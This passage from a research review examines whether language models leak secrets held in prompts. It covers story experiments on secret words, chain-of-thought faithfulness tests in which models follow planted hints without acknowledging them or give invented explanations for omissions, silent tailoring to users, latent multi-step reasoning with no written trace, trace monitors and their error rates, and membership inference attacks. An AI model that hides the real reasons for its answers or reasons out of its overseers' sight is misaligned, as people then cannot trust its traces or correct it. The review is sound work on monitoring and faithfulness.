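A score of 25% means the reader picked the wrong story three times out of four. Suppose one story hides "patience" and the other hides "copper". The first is full of speed and rage because the model is avoiding patience. The second may feature a calm old man, since nothing about copper rules him out, so a reader looking for patience picks the second story. A reader who knows that the model was avoiding its word can choose the other story each time and score 75%.

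For GPT-5.4, reversal turns 8.8% into 91.2%, which is further from chance than any other score in the table. Under the milder instruction, reversal would give only 58%, so the stronger instruction made this model's stories much more revealing. Only DeepSeek V3.2 stayed near 50%, but its average could still combine words it wrote towards with words it wrote away from.

The stronger instruction made the secrets much harder to name. Across all seven models, the readers named the word in 45 of 210 attempts under the milder instruction and in only 2 of 210 under the stronger one. Avoidance therefore gave the models considerable practical secrecy, but most came nowhere near complete secrecy.

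What a story leaves out can identify the secret word. When told to avoid all associations with the secret, Sonnet 4.6 set 10 or 11 of its 15 stories in a lighthouse, including the ones for "violin", "copper" and "entropy". It set the story for "lighthouse" in a hospital waiting room.

A reader who knows this habit and sees a story without a lighthouse can narrow the 15 words down to the four or five whose stories lacked one, which raises the probability that the secret is "lighthouse" from 7% to between 20% and 25%. If the model left out lighthouses equally often with each of the other secret words, three such stories in a row from the same assistant would raise the probability to about 80%. The omission can reveal the word, just as a PIN can be identified if it is the only number a model never prints.

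Reversing the reader's choices helps only if the observer knows which instruction the model received. With Opus 4.6, the reader was right 78% of the time under one instruction and 25% under the other. If both instructions were equally likely, the reader would be right about 52% of the time overall, and reversing every choice would do no better. Whether to reverse can also depend on the word. With GPT-5.4 under the milder instruction, the reader was right every time for "entropy" and never for "bracket". An observer could learn these patterns by experimenting with the same public model, but this takes more work than reading two stories.

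Holtzman and West also tried telling the reader about the avoidance and asking it to look for topics that seemed to be missing. This usually worked less well than mechanically reversing the answers. For Opus 4.6, it gave 59.5%, compared with 75% from reversal, and for GPT-5.4, it gave 42.9%, compared with 91.2%. For Grok 4, both methods gave about 70%.

### What strengthens or weakens the influence

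Moving the secret from the system prompt to the user's message raised the score from 78% to 94% for DeepSeek V3.2 and from 71% to 87% for Sonnet 4.6, but hardly changed it for Opus 4.6. GPT-5.4's score rose from 42% to 56%, which is about as far above chance as it had been below.

The kind of text mattered even more. Jokes with a long build-up leaked in about 70% of comparisons for Sonnet and DeepSeek. Essays were nearly as long as stories, but only Llama 4's clearly leaked, at 71%. When Llama 4's secret was "violin", for instance, it wrote about live music. Holtzman and West think the essay's rigid form leaves less room for the secret to affect the text.

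Short jokes leave almost no room. Opus told the same joke about atoms for 11 of the 15 words and a joke about a librarian for the other four. The words seem to have had no thematic influence on these jokes, but complete secrecy requires more than that. Without a secret, Opus told the librarian joke all 15 times, so a reader who knew its habits could take the atom joke as a sign that the prompt contained a secret. (The prompt without a secret also called the model a creative writer, which may explain part of the difference.)

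Larger models seem to leak more. Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters showed no detectable leakage, while the 70-billion version scored 84%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the score rose from 59% at 4 billion parameters to 83% or 84% at 12 and 27 billion. But each model normally read its own stories, so a small model may score near chance because it reads poorly, even if its stories leak. The choice of reader affects the score. Opus picked the right DeepSeek story 87% of the time, and DeepSeek itself only 78%. *Scaling Down Semantic Leakage* (Smilga, 2025) tested Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and also found less semantic leakage in smaller models, though some medium-sized models leaked more than larger ones.

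Holtzman and West suspect that current models are too predictable to hide a secret's influence under random variation. If so, choosing tokens more randomly might help. Karabag and colleagues tried this in The Chameleon by raising the *temperature*, which controls this randomness. An exposed Llama 3.1 chameleon then guessed the secret word 88% of the time, up from 86%.

The game tests the idea only indirectly, because informed players have to hint at the word, while a storyteller has no reason to. But it suggests models can adjust how much they reveal. When a GPT-4.1 chameleon saw only a later player's clue, it guessed the secret word much less often than from the first player's clue. Later players could see the earlier clues and may have responded by giving vaguer ones.

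For most models, the decoy hid the secret better than the plain instruction did. The decoy prompt told the model to focus on another word, such as "copper" when the secret was "violin", and to mention neither. With Llama 4, the reader's score for the real secret fell from 79% to 51%, while its score for the decoy was 71%. The score for the real secret fell by 16 to 19 points for DeepSeek and Opus, but the decoy did not help Sonnet.

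In the guessing test, readers found the real secret in 12 of 75 attempts and the decoy in 9, but never both in the same attempt. Holtzman and West take this as a sign that a model writes towards one concept at a time, but the numbers are too small to show it. Even if the two kinds of success were unrelated, readers would be expected to find both in only one or two of the 75 attempts, and there would be about a one in four chance that they never did.

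The experiment also paired each secret with a fixed decoy. An observer who knew the pairs could infer the secret "violin" from a story about copper, its decoy. A developer using this method would need to choose the decoy at random.

### How far to trust the story experiment

For each model and instruction, the distinguishing test included 420 trials but only 15 stories. The stories form 105 pairs, and the reader judged each pair four times, once in each order for each of the two words. Each word's score, such as GPT-5.4's 0% for "bracket" or 100% for "entropy", therefore rests on 28 judgments of a single story.

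Holtzman and West calculated their significance levels as if all 420 trials were independent. If they were, a score would typically be off by about 2.4 percentage points through chance. The real uncertainty is larger because scores vary between words. If the scores for individual words have a standard deviation of 35 points, which seems plausible for GPT-5.4 given the range from 0% to 100%, an average over 15 words would typically be off by about 9 points. Llama 4's 79.3% would still be well above chance, and GPT-5.4's 8.8% well below it, but GPT-5.4's 41.9% under the milder instruction could easily be luck.

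When the test was repeated with 15 randomly sampled common nouns, such as "judge" and "banker", the four models that had scored highest still scored between 60% and 70%. With words that each model chose for itself, they scored between 63% and 78%. GPT-5.4 scored 41% and 33%, below chance both times, so its tendency to steer its writing away from its secrets may be real after all.

The lower scores for common nouns also suggest that leakage depends on how distinctive the secret is. A bank balance doesn't call up particular images the way "violin" calls up strings, bows and concert halls. A confidential fact such as a planned merger lies somewhere in between. The prompts made leakage unusually likely, because they contained almost nothing besides the secret word that could suggest a topic. Holtzman and West acknowledge that a longer prompt might mask the secret. They did not formally test human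 readers, so it is unclear how often an ordinary person would notice anything.

The experiment does not isolate the effect of private reasoning. The secret word was in the prompt, and the researchers did not compare the same model with reasoning switched on and off. Reasoning about what to avoid could make a model's story more revealing, or it could help the model choose an unrelated topic. The results show only that including the word in the prompt, with an instruction about it, affects the story.

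### Is this the white bear effect?

Holtzman and West compare their results to being told not to think of an elephant. The comparison goes back to the psychologist Daniel Wegner, whose *Ironic processes of mental control* (1994) set out a theory of why people fail to suppress thoughts. According to the theory, a person trying not to think of a white bear relies on two processes. An *operating process*, which takes effort, looks for other things to think about. A *monitoring process*, which takes less effort, searches for signs of the unwanted thought so that the operating process can respond.

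The monitor has to stay sensitive to white bears to work, but this causes little trouble while the operating process keeps the mind busy with something else. Distraction, stress or time pressure weakens the operating process but leaves the monitor running, which makes the unwanted thought more likely to surface. *How to Think, Say, or Do Precisely the Worst Thing* (Wegner, 2009) describes a word association experiment in which people under time pressure blurted out a word more often when they were trying to suppress it than when they were trying to concentrate on it.

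The closest human parallel to the story experiment is *Don't Talk About Pink Elephants!*, a 2006 study by Lane, Groisman and Ferreira. A speaker described a triangle to a listener while only the speaker could see a second, larger triangle. Calling the first one a "small triangle" revealed that there was another. Speakers said "small" more often when the researchers had told them to conceal the larger triangle.

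The theory is disputed. Niczyporuk (2025), in *The effectiveness and adaptiveness of suppressing unwanted thoughts*, reviews the experiments and concludes that suppression usually works while people are attempting it, except perhaps when they are distracted. The best-known result, that the thought returns more often after people stop suppressing it, has been hard to replicate. It was no longer statistically significant after one meta-analysis corrected for signs of publication bias. The exception for distracted people also has other possible explanations. *Reconsidering thought suppression and ironic processing* argues that the task used to distract people forces them to keep switching between tasks, which could disrupt suppression without any monitor.

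A model shows an ironic effect only if telling it to suppress a word gives the word more influence than just mentioning it does. Holtzman and West made this comparison and mostly found the opposite. When the prompt stated the word without asking for secrecy, the readers picked the right story 97% to 100% of the time for four of the five main models. Telling the model not to reveal the word lowered this by 20 to 27 points for Llama, DeepSeek and Sonnet, and from 99% to 42% for GPT-5.4. For Opus, the score was 78% either way.

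When told to avoid all associations with the word, most models steered their writing away from it, whereas Wegner's theory predicts that the unwanted word will come up. The experiment therefore shows that models have difficulty cancelling the influence of a word they have seen, but not that forbidding the word causes the leak.

Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, looked for an ironic effect more directly. They gave nine open models prompts containing a topic, an instruction not to mention a certain word, and then up to 1,024 tokens of filler, and measured how probable the forbidden word was as the next token. In most models, it was more probable soon after the instruction than after the longest fillers, a pattern they call ironic rebound. The exception, GPT-OSS-20B, showed little or no rebound.

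The comparison with long fillers can't separate an ironic effect from ordinary repetition. Language models tend to repeat recent words, so a forbidden word could become less probable as more text follows it, even if "do not" had no effect. A better comparison would use a prompt that mentions the same word at the same distance without forbidding it. Several of the models, including GPT-2, also weren't trained to follow instructions, so their failure to obey one is not very informative. The researchers measured only probabilities and didn't have the models write replies, so the results don't show how often the word would appear in use.

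Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, did examine what models wrote. Their example is a model told to describe a kitchen without mentioning knives, which may end up writing about cutting boards and chopping. In their tests, texts that successfully avoided a forbidden concept were still measurably closer to it in meaning than texts from prompts that never mentioned it. (The concept was also detectable in the models' internal activity.) This is good evidence of thematic leakage in another setting. But because the comparison prompts never mentioned the concept, this study too leaves open whether forbidding a concept has any effect beyond that of mentioning it.

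### Reasoning towards an answer that the model must not reveal

In one experiment, telling a model to conceal a secret increased the secret's influence on its writing by at least one measure. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, studied a method of producing training data in which a model receives a question with its answer and writes reasoning that might have led there. Other models then learn from this reasoning. The first model may merely justify the answer it has seen, which is poor preparation for models that must find answers themselves. An obvious remedy is to tell the first model not to reveal the answer until the end.

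The researchers measured the influence of the answer in three ways. The simplest counts words that the reasoning shares with the answer but not with the question. The second looks at each token in turn. Let $Q$ be the question, $A$ the answer and $r_1,\dots,r_n$ the tokens of the reasoning, and let $H$ stand for the model's uncertainty about the next token. The measure is

$$\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^{n}\Big[H(r_t\mid Q,\,r_1,\dots,r_{t-1})-H(r_t\mid Q,\,A,\,r_1,\dots,r_{t-1})\Big].$$

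Each term is how much seeing the answer reduces the model's uncertainty about what comes next. If the answer doesn't change the model's predictions, every term is zero. The third measure works in the opposite direction. It is how much reading the reasoning helps someone predict the answer.

The table gives results for a small Qwen3 model, based on 5,000 examples per method. The researchers scaled the scores using reference texts, including reasoning written without the answer at the low end and the answer itself at the high end.

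| Instruction to the writer | Words shared with the answer | Influence of the answer on each token | How well the reasoning predicts the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No request for secrecy | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 |
| Don't reveal the answer until the end | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 |
| The same with a stronger warning | 40.5 | 52.7 | 49.4 |
| Write an abstract outline first | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 |

The instruction made the reasoning look slightly less dependent on the answer, but the individual tokens depended on it more. Peng and colleagues use Wegner's theory to explain this, arguing that the model has to keep checking its words against the answer to avoid revealing it. That is possible, but they measured only the dependence, and there is a simpler explanation. Reasoning that has to lead up to an answer without stating it must avoid certain words, and someone who knows the answer can predict the resulting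 wording better than someone who doesn't.

The third measure is closest to what an observer could learn, and by that measure the instruction slightly reduced the leak, even though the model depended more on the answer. The setting also differs from keeping a secret, because the reasoning is supposed to reach the answer eventually.

The outline worked much better than the prohibition. The model first listed the steps of the reasoning in general terms, such as "calculate the ratio", and then wrote the full version from that outline. Like the decoy word, the outline gave the model something to follow instead of something to avoid. The outlined reasoning was also better training data. Qwen3 8B scored 39.4% on a test of long conversations after training on it, 38.2% after training on reasoning written without any request for secrecy, and 33.0% after training on reasoning written under the stronger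 warning. A count of shared words would not have predicted the drop to 33.0%, since the reasoning written under the warning shared fewer words with the answer than the reasoning written without it.

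## Does a trace that omits the fact show that the fact was not used?

Reasoning models often copy a forbidden fact into their traces, but many traces contain no sign of it. Whether a clean trace shows that the model didn't use the fact depends on the trace's *faithfulness*, the degree to which it reports what produced the answer. Many researchers seem to take faithfulness for granted. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chain-of-thought (CoT) traces also treated them as a way to interpret the model. Among papers on medical AI, 16 of 42 did.

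### The hint experiment

Researchers can't look up a model's real reasons, so they plant one and check whether the trace mentions it. Turpin and colleagues introduced this method in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). According to *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, an essay on the dispute, they wrote sets of similar questions that differed in a biasing feature, which affected the answers but didn't come up in the traces.

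Later versions mostly follow the same steps. Researchers ask a model a question and record its answer, then ask again with a hint that points to a particular wrong answer. They keep only the cases where the model switches to that answer. The *disclosure rate* is the share of these cases in which the model acknowledges the hint in its trace.

*CRoS* (2026), which presents a training method meant to make traces more faithful, describes two models that had to find the probability of exactly two heads in six fair coin flips. The answer is 15/64, or about 0.234. Both models got it right without a hint, but wrong when the hint was a block of invented metadata that listed the answer as about 0.246. One worked out the correct value, noted that the metadata gave a different one, and recalculated to match. The other adopted the wrong value without mentioning the metadata, so a reader of its trace would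 see only a mistake in arithmetic.

Some answers would have changed without any hint, because models choose their tokens at random. Suppose that a model switches to the hinted answer on 40 of 100 questions and that 24 of those traces acknowledge the hint. The disclosure rate seems to be 60%. Now the researchers ask all 100 questions a second time without hints, and 8 answers happen to move to the option that the hint would have named. About 8 of the 40 switches were therefore probably chance, and a trace can't disclose an influence that didn't exist. If $n$ is the number of switches, $c$ the number expected by chance and $m$ the number of traces that acknowledge the hint, the corrected rate is

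$$\frac{m}{n-c} = \frac{24}{40-8} = 75\%.$$

This assumes that none of the 24 acknowledgments came from a chance switch.

The correction can matter a lot. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet the same 198 difficult science questions twice, without any hint. The model got 52 questions wrong the first time, but it got 16 of those right the second time. In an experiment whose hints named the correct answers, all 16 changes would have looked like secret uses of the hint.

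### How often models acknowledge the hint

The best-known results come from *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic. The researchers gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 multiple-choice questions with six kinds of hint, according to *Reasoning for No Reason*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. Some hints were innocent, such as a user's own guess. Others appeared in prompts which said that the model had gained unauthorized access to the system and then gave the answer. When the models appeared to rely on a hint, Claude mentioned it in its trace 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

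In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions and temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness. Disclosure rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models did not clearly disclose more often than smaller ones. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8%, nearly twice its rate in the Anthropic study. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgment.

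The percentage of traces counted as acknowledging the hint depends on how acknowledgment is defined, as the study's two scoring methods show. One used Claude Sonnet 4 to judge whether the trace depended on the hint to reach its answer. The other first searched for telltale words such as "professor", counted any match as disclosure, and passed only the remaining traces to a panel of three models. The table shows the percentage for each method.

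| Hint | Cases where the answer switched | Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | Word search, then panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5 | 68.6 |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9 | 97.3 |
| Metadata lists this answer | 1,531 | 69.9 | 60.4 |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7 | 80.6 |
| Unauthorized access revealed this answer | 3,232 | 79.4 | 88.4 |

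Models almost always mention the professor's opinion, according to the word search, but it is among the influences they acknowledge least under the stricter judgment of whether they admit relying on it. Both results can be right, because a trace may mention the professor and then argue for the answer on other grounds. The word search is more relevant to secrecy, since a mention reveals the hint whether or not the model admits relying on it. The stricter judgment is better for learning why the model answered as it did.

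Young's models usually disclosed improperly obtained answers, which they might have been expected to keep quiet about. The disclosure rate for these answers was the highest of the five hints by Claude's judgments and second to the professor's opinion by the word search. Young's hint explicitly told the model to use the information, and a model is likely to comment on text about a break-in. DeepSeek-R1 also acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time in an experiment by Cornish and Rogers that Young describes. A forbidden fact that makes the answer better may resemble a helpful hint more than a harmful one.

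The hints came with no instruction to keep them secret, so these rates don't directly estimate how often a model would conceal its use of a forbidden fact. Such an instruction could make models mention the fact less often, or more often if they discuss whether they may share it.

Final answers are less informative than traces. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, a second study of the same 12 models, Young (2026) searched for hint-related words in 10,506 cases where a model had followed a misleading hint. The words appeared only in the trace in 55.4% of cases and in neither the trace nor the answer in 11.8%, so about two thirds of the answers did not contain them.

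### Facts that the model finds for itself

In the hint experiments, the hint sits next to the question and usually states the answer outright. An assistant is more likely to come across a sensitive fact in an email or a calendar, as with the user who seemed to be looking for another job. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of influence in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies...*. In one scenario, the question is about a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and the context suggests that the user is liberal or conservative.

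The researchers either stated the user's preference in a summary or left the model to infer it from raw material such as emails and browsing history. They put the same text either in the user's message or in the output of a software tool. Then they checked whether the answer matched the user's preference and whether the trace recorded a decision to tailor the answer. If half of all answers match the preference and 40% of those have such a trace, then 30% of all answers match it with no such decision in the trace.

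All 15 open-weight models recorded the decision less often when the preference came through a tool or when they had to infer it. Silent tailoring was 3 to 21 percentage points more common with tool output than with user messages. Instructing the models to say how each source had shaped the answer narrowed this gap in seven models and widened it in four. In four of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because silent tailoring became more common with user messages.

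Some of the silent cases may be coincidences. Each scenario appears once with each user preference, so a model that picks a side without regard to the user will sometimes pick the user's. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by counting only cases where the same model had not picked a side when it had no information about the user. But a model may pick a side in one run and not in another for reasons unrelated to the user.

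They also had another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, read the conversations and score how tailored each answer seemed. When it saw both the answer and the trace, it ranked a tailored answer above an untailored one 71% to 73% of the time (chance is 50%). Leaving out the trace lowered that rate by at most two points, and for tool output the difference was too small to detect. Nearly all of the usable evidence was therefore in the answers and the context.

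### Asking the model why

If the trace omits the fact, a developer could ask the model what influenced its answer. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works. They asked three models for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, and inserted an instruction into each model's reasoning to leave out an obvious candidate. Some instructions included a mild reason, for example that pseudoscientists had exploited Einstein's name. Others included an extreme one, that Einstein was human and the model hated humans.

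Without the inserted reasoning, the expected name appeared in more than 99% of lists. With it, the name appeared in 7% to 44%, depending on the model and the reason. The researchers then asked the models why the name was missing. With the extreme reason, Qwen3-8B disclosed the inserted reasoning 1.0% of the time, DeepSeek-R1 5.1% and Qwen3-235B 17.9%. With the mild reason, the rates were 14.2%, 35.3% and 70.9%. The models typically gave another explanation, such as wanting to represent a range of fields.

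These rates are probably somewhat too low, because the researchers asked the follow-up question for all 30,000 samples, including those where the model had named the person and so had no omission to explain. With the mild reason, DeepSeek-R1 named the person in 43.6% of its lists. If all its disclosures came from the other 56.4%, it disclosed the reason for about 63% of the lists that omitted the name. The same adjustment raises its rate for the extreme reason only to about 7%.

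One of the disclosing replies described the contents of the model's private "think" section, so in that case, at least, the model still had access to the sentence. If the software discards earlier reasoning, the model's explanation for leaving Einstein out can only be a guess. In either case, a plausible explanation from the model is poor evidence that a forbidden fact did not affect its answer.

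### Reasoning without a written trace

A model can use a fact without writing it down because it does a lot of computation before each token. In a single *forward pass*, the model turns the text so far into numbers, passes them through a fixed series of layers, and outputs probabilities for the next token. Later layers can build on the results of earlier ones, so a model can retrieve one fact, use it to retrieve a second, and use the second to determine the next token, without either fact appearing in the text.

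Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (2026) measured how often models can combine facts they recall when they must answer immediately, without writing out any reasoning. A two-step question might ask which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. The model has to recall that Tesla died at 86 and that element 86 is radon. Gemini 3 Pro got 60% of two-step questions and 34% of three-step questions right. Claude Opus 4 got 31% and 7%, and the much older GPT-4 got 9.7% and 3.9%. No model did much better than chance on four-step questions. Gemini's figures are a little uncertain, because its reasoning can't be switched off and Greenblatt had to suppress it by writing the start of the model's reply.

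Forbidden facts are often in the prompt, which makes them easier to use without written reasoning. When Greenblatt supplied tables containing the necessary facts and repeated them along with the question, Claude Opus 4.5 answered every two-step and three-step question correctly and more than 75% of the four-step ones. The assistant that chooses payment terms needs only one step, from "short of cash" to "pay later", so its choice could depend on the bank balance even if its trace discusses only the supplier's reliability. Steering a story away from patience probably takes no written reasoning either.

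The models in these tests date from January 2026 or earlier, and the improvement since GPT-4 suggests that current ones can do more. But the ability declines quickly as problems get longer. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) cut off models' reasoning at different points. With no written steps, accuracy on fairly easy mathematics problems was still around 20% in languages such as French and Chinese. On competition problems, the researchers found hardly any sign of unwritten reasoning.

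A model has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited number of sequential steps in one forward pass. Writing down an intermediate result lets the next pass start from it. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) proves that for tasks made up of many sequential steps, no training method can compress the reasoning into a few tokens. Meaningless filler tokens don't help, because their content is fixed in advance and carries no result forward.

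Greenblatt found that filler (counting from 1 to 300) raised Gemini's score on three-step questions from 18% to 34%. This can be consistent with the theorem, which limits the length of a chain of dependent steps. Filler gives a model more room for parallel work, which may make it more reliable on chains short enough to fit.

How close models come to the limit depends on training. *The Depth Ceiling* (2026) studied models that learned to plan when training rewarded only the final result. These models learned deeper strategies than earlier work had suggested. Small models trained on gradually harder problems did much better, and can plan at least 15 steps ahead in one pass.

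The limit also depends on a model's design. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, has proposed a way to measure *opaque serial depth*, the longest chain of computation that doesn't pass through something a person can read (*An operationalization of opaque serial depth*). In an ordinary reasoning model, written tokens interrupt the chain. A model that passed internal numbers instead of words from one step to the next could compute far more without leaving a readable record.

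### Is omission the same as unfaithfulness?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the hint experiment doesn't distinguish unfaithful traces from incomplete ones. A short trace can't report billions of calculations, so it may leave out the hint and still describe other parts of the reasoning correctly. In their experiments with three small models, at least 80% of the traces in every setting failed the usual test. They then tested these traces in other ways.

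First, they drew more samples. If a model mentions the hint only sometimes, its silence in one trace may just reflect what that trace happened to include. When the hint was the professor's opinion, Gemma 3 4B had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning it in at least one of 16 traces, while the other two models stayed below 50%. The extra samples made little difference for metadata and visual markers.

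This supports their argument less than it may seem to. If each trace independently had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance of at least one mention in 16 traces would be $1-0.87^{16}$, or about 89%. A developer normally reads only one trace, so the relevant figure is 13%. The automatic judge was also unreliable, and 16 traces gave it 16 chances to report a false mention. When Zaman and Srivastava checked its output by hand, only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones.

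Their second argument is better. They measured how much of the hint's effect passes through the trace, even when the trace doesn't mention the hint. Let $p(x,c)$ be the probability of the hinted answer when the model sees question $x$ and trace $c$. Let $x_h$ be the question with the hint and $c_h$ the trace that the model wrote after seeing it. The direct and indirect effects are the averages of

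$$p(x_h,c)-p(x,c) \qquad\text{and}\qquad p(x,c_h)-p(x,c).$$

The indirect effect is the change in the answer's probability when the model is given a trace written with the hint, but not the hint itself. Suppose the hinted answer has a probability of 20% with the original question and trace. If adding the hint but keeping the original trace raises this to 35%, the direct effect is 15 points. If leaving out the hint but using the trace written with it raises the probability from 20% to 40%, the indirect effect is 20 points.

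When the hint was a professor's opinion, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three small models on all three question sets. Traces that never mentioned the professor still made the hinted answer more likely, partly by weakening the case for the other options. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that these traces are more than after-the-fact excuses, which seems right.

The same result is a problem for secrecy. If a trace can push a model that never saw the hint towards the hinted answer, the trace contains information about the hint that an observer could also use. A trace can therefore leave out some of the model's reasons and still fail to keep the fact secret.

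### When the trace is more informative

METR makes a different case for traces. The hints in the Anthropic experiments were simple enough for models to understand in a single forward pass, so writing about them would have served no purpose. METR therefore wrote 131 hints of varying difficulty for hard mathematics problems that the models couldn't otherwise solve. In one, a software update gave the answer as the number of characters in a Latin phrase plus 4,002. The researchers measured how often a model could decipher each hint without writing anything.

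Of 21,272 traces where the hint required written reasoning, only three plausibly omitted both the steps and any mention of the hint. This standard is looser than the usual one, because a trace passed if it contained the calculation, even if it falsely attributed the numbers to a dream. The usual standard requires the trace to mention the hint, and by that standard the models were unreliable even with difficult hints.

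METR also had OpenAI's o3 read the traces without seeing the hints and decide whether the model had used one. It caught 99.3% of the cases where the model had used a hint and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the cases where it hadn't. It caught 99% even for hints that needed no written reasoning, perhaps because a correct answer to a very hard problem looks odd without a derivation.

This detector's flags would be less reliable in ordinary use. If 1% of a model's answers depended on a hint, the detector would correctly flag about 10 in every 1,000 answers and wrongly flag about 38, so only about one flag in five would be right. METR's cases were also unusually clear, because the prompts strongly encouraged the models to use the hints and the comparison traces came from easier problems.

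These results suggest that a clean trace is better evidence about complicated uses of a fact than about simple ones. If a model had to work out from a year of irregular invoices when a company would run out of money, a trace without that calculation would be good evidence that it hadn't done so. If the model can read in the prompt that the company is short of cash, a clean trace is only weak evidence that this fact didn't affect which payment terms it chose.

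### Comparing runs with and without the fact

Comparing the two answers in the hint experiment shows whether the hint affected the answer, without anyone reading a trace. A developer can test a forbidden fact the same way, by changing only that fact in the prompt and comparing the answers.

Suppose the developer runs the purchasing assistant 100 times with a note that the company is short of cash and 100 times with a note that it has plenty. The assistant chooses the 90-day terms 62 times in the first case and 41 times in the second, and none of the 200 traces mentions cash. The gap of 21 points is about three times the typical random variation of 7 points, so the choice almost certainly depends on the fact, even though the traces alone would suggest that it doesn't.

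Replacing the fact is usually better than deleting it. Deleting the note about cash, along with the instruction to keep it secret, also removes a warning that may make the assistant more cautious about everything, so a difference between the two sets of answers could come from the warning. If the fact in the note is replaced and the instruction is kept, only the fact differs.

The comparison can correct an answer as well as test it. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) describes software that removes a hint that the explanation doesn't credit and then calls the model again. If the model always gives the same reply to the same prompt, the new answer must be the one it would have given without the hint. Under this assumption, the method gets a perfect disclosure rate because the only answers that still depend on a hint are those whose explanations credit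 it, but the model itself is no more likely than before to credit the hints it uses.

Such comparisons require control over the prompt, which users normally don't have but the developer does. They are harder when the fact is in the weights, because the developer would need a second model with the same training except for that fact. The developer also has to choose which parts of the output to compare. In the payment example, counting the chosen terms reveals the dependence, but if the fact affected only the tone of the accompanying email, the counts would match and the developer would have to compare the emails too.

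## What can outsiders infer from repeated queries, scores and timing?

A developer can check whether a fact affects a model's answers by replacing the fact and running the model again. Outsiders can't edit another company's prompt or training data, but they can often run the same comparison on their own copies and see which version the real system resembles. Researchers first developed this method for training data.

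### Was this text in the training data?

Shokri, Stronati and colleagues introduced membership inference in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2017). Researchers usually frame it as a game in which a challenger tosses a coin to decide whether to include a certain text in a model's training data, then trains the model. The attacker gets the text and access to the model, and has to say whether the text was included.

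The simplest attack uses the model's *loss* on the text, which measures how badly the model predicts it. For a text made of the tokens $x_1,\dots,x_n$,

$$L = -\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}).$$

Training lowers the loss on the training texts, so the attacker answers "member" if a text's loss $L$ is below some threshold. This test can be wrong because some texts are easier to predict than others. A famous nursery rhyme has a low loss whether or not this particular copy was in the data, and a page of serial numbers may have a high loss even if it was in the data.

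Stronger attacks correct for this with *reference models*. The attacker trains many models similar to the target, some with the text and some without it, and records the loss of each. The likelihood ratio attack, known as LiRA, then asks how probable the target's loss would be in each group:

$$\Lambda = \frac{p(L\mid \text{text in the training data})}{p(L\mid \text{text not in the training data})}.$$

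Suppose the losses average 2.0 in models trained on the text and 2.3 in models that weren't, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in both groups. A target with a loss of 2.05 is half a standard deviation from the first average and two and a half from the second. If the losses follow a normal distribution, $\Lambda$ is about 20, which is strong evidence that the text was in the target's training data.

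Average accuracy is a poor summary of such an attack. Suppose an attack identifies 1% of members with certainty and guesses at random on everything else. It is right 50.25% of the time, which looks harmless, but it exposes everyone in that 1%. Researchers therefore report the true-positive rate (the share of members that the attack flags) at a low false-positive rate (the share of non-members that it wrongly flags).

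The false-positive rate has to be low because members, the texts that were in the training data, are usually rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 candidate texts are members. An attack that flags 10% of members and 1% of non-members makes 10 correct flags and 99 wrong ones. A stricter threshold that flags 2% of members and 0.01% of non-members gives two correct flags and about one wrong one. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) found that LiRA's precision, the share of its flags that are correct, fell from near-perfect to much lower when members were rare and the models were well regularized, meaning trained in ways that limit memorization. LiRA's scores were still useful for ranking texts by risk.

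### How well does this work on language models?

Reference models take a lot of compute to train, so most studies of language models have used weaker attacks without them. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters on web text. They report the AUC, the probability that the attack gives a random member a higher score than a random non-member. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

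The AUC never reached 0.7 when the models saw each text once, as is common in large training runs, and had an amount of data suited to their size. It was 0.699 for a model with 85 million parameters and 0.553 for the largest model. With normally distributed losses, an AUC of 0.7 means the two average losses are only about three quarters of a standard deviation apart, compared with three in the example above. Repetition made membership easier to detect. Over ten passes through the same data, the AUC for a 140-million-parameter model rose from 0.573 to 0.797.

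Even the most confident guesses were often wrong. Half of the candidate texts in the test were members of the training set, compared with 713 of the 1,000 texts with the highest scores. If only one candidate in a hundred had been a member, about 2% of texts with scores this high would have been members. Detecting a text is also different from recovering it. Hayes and colleagues could not get the model to reproduce any of the 713 with meaningful probability, and the easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of reproducing it.

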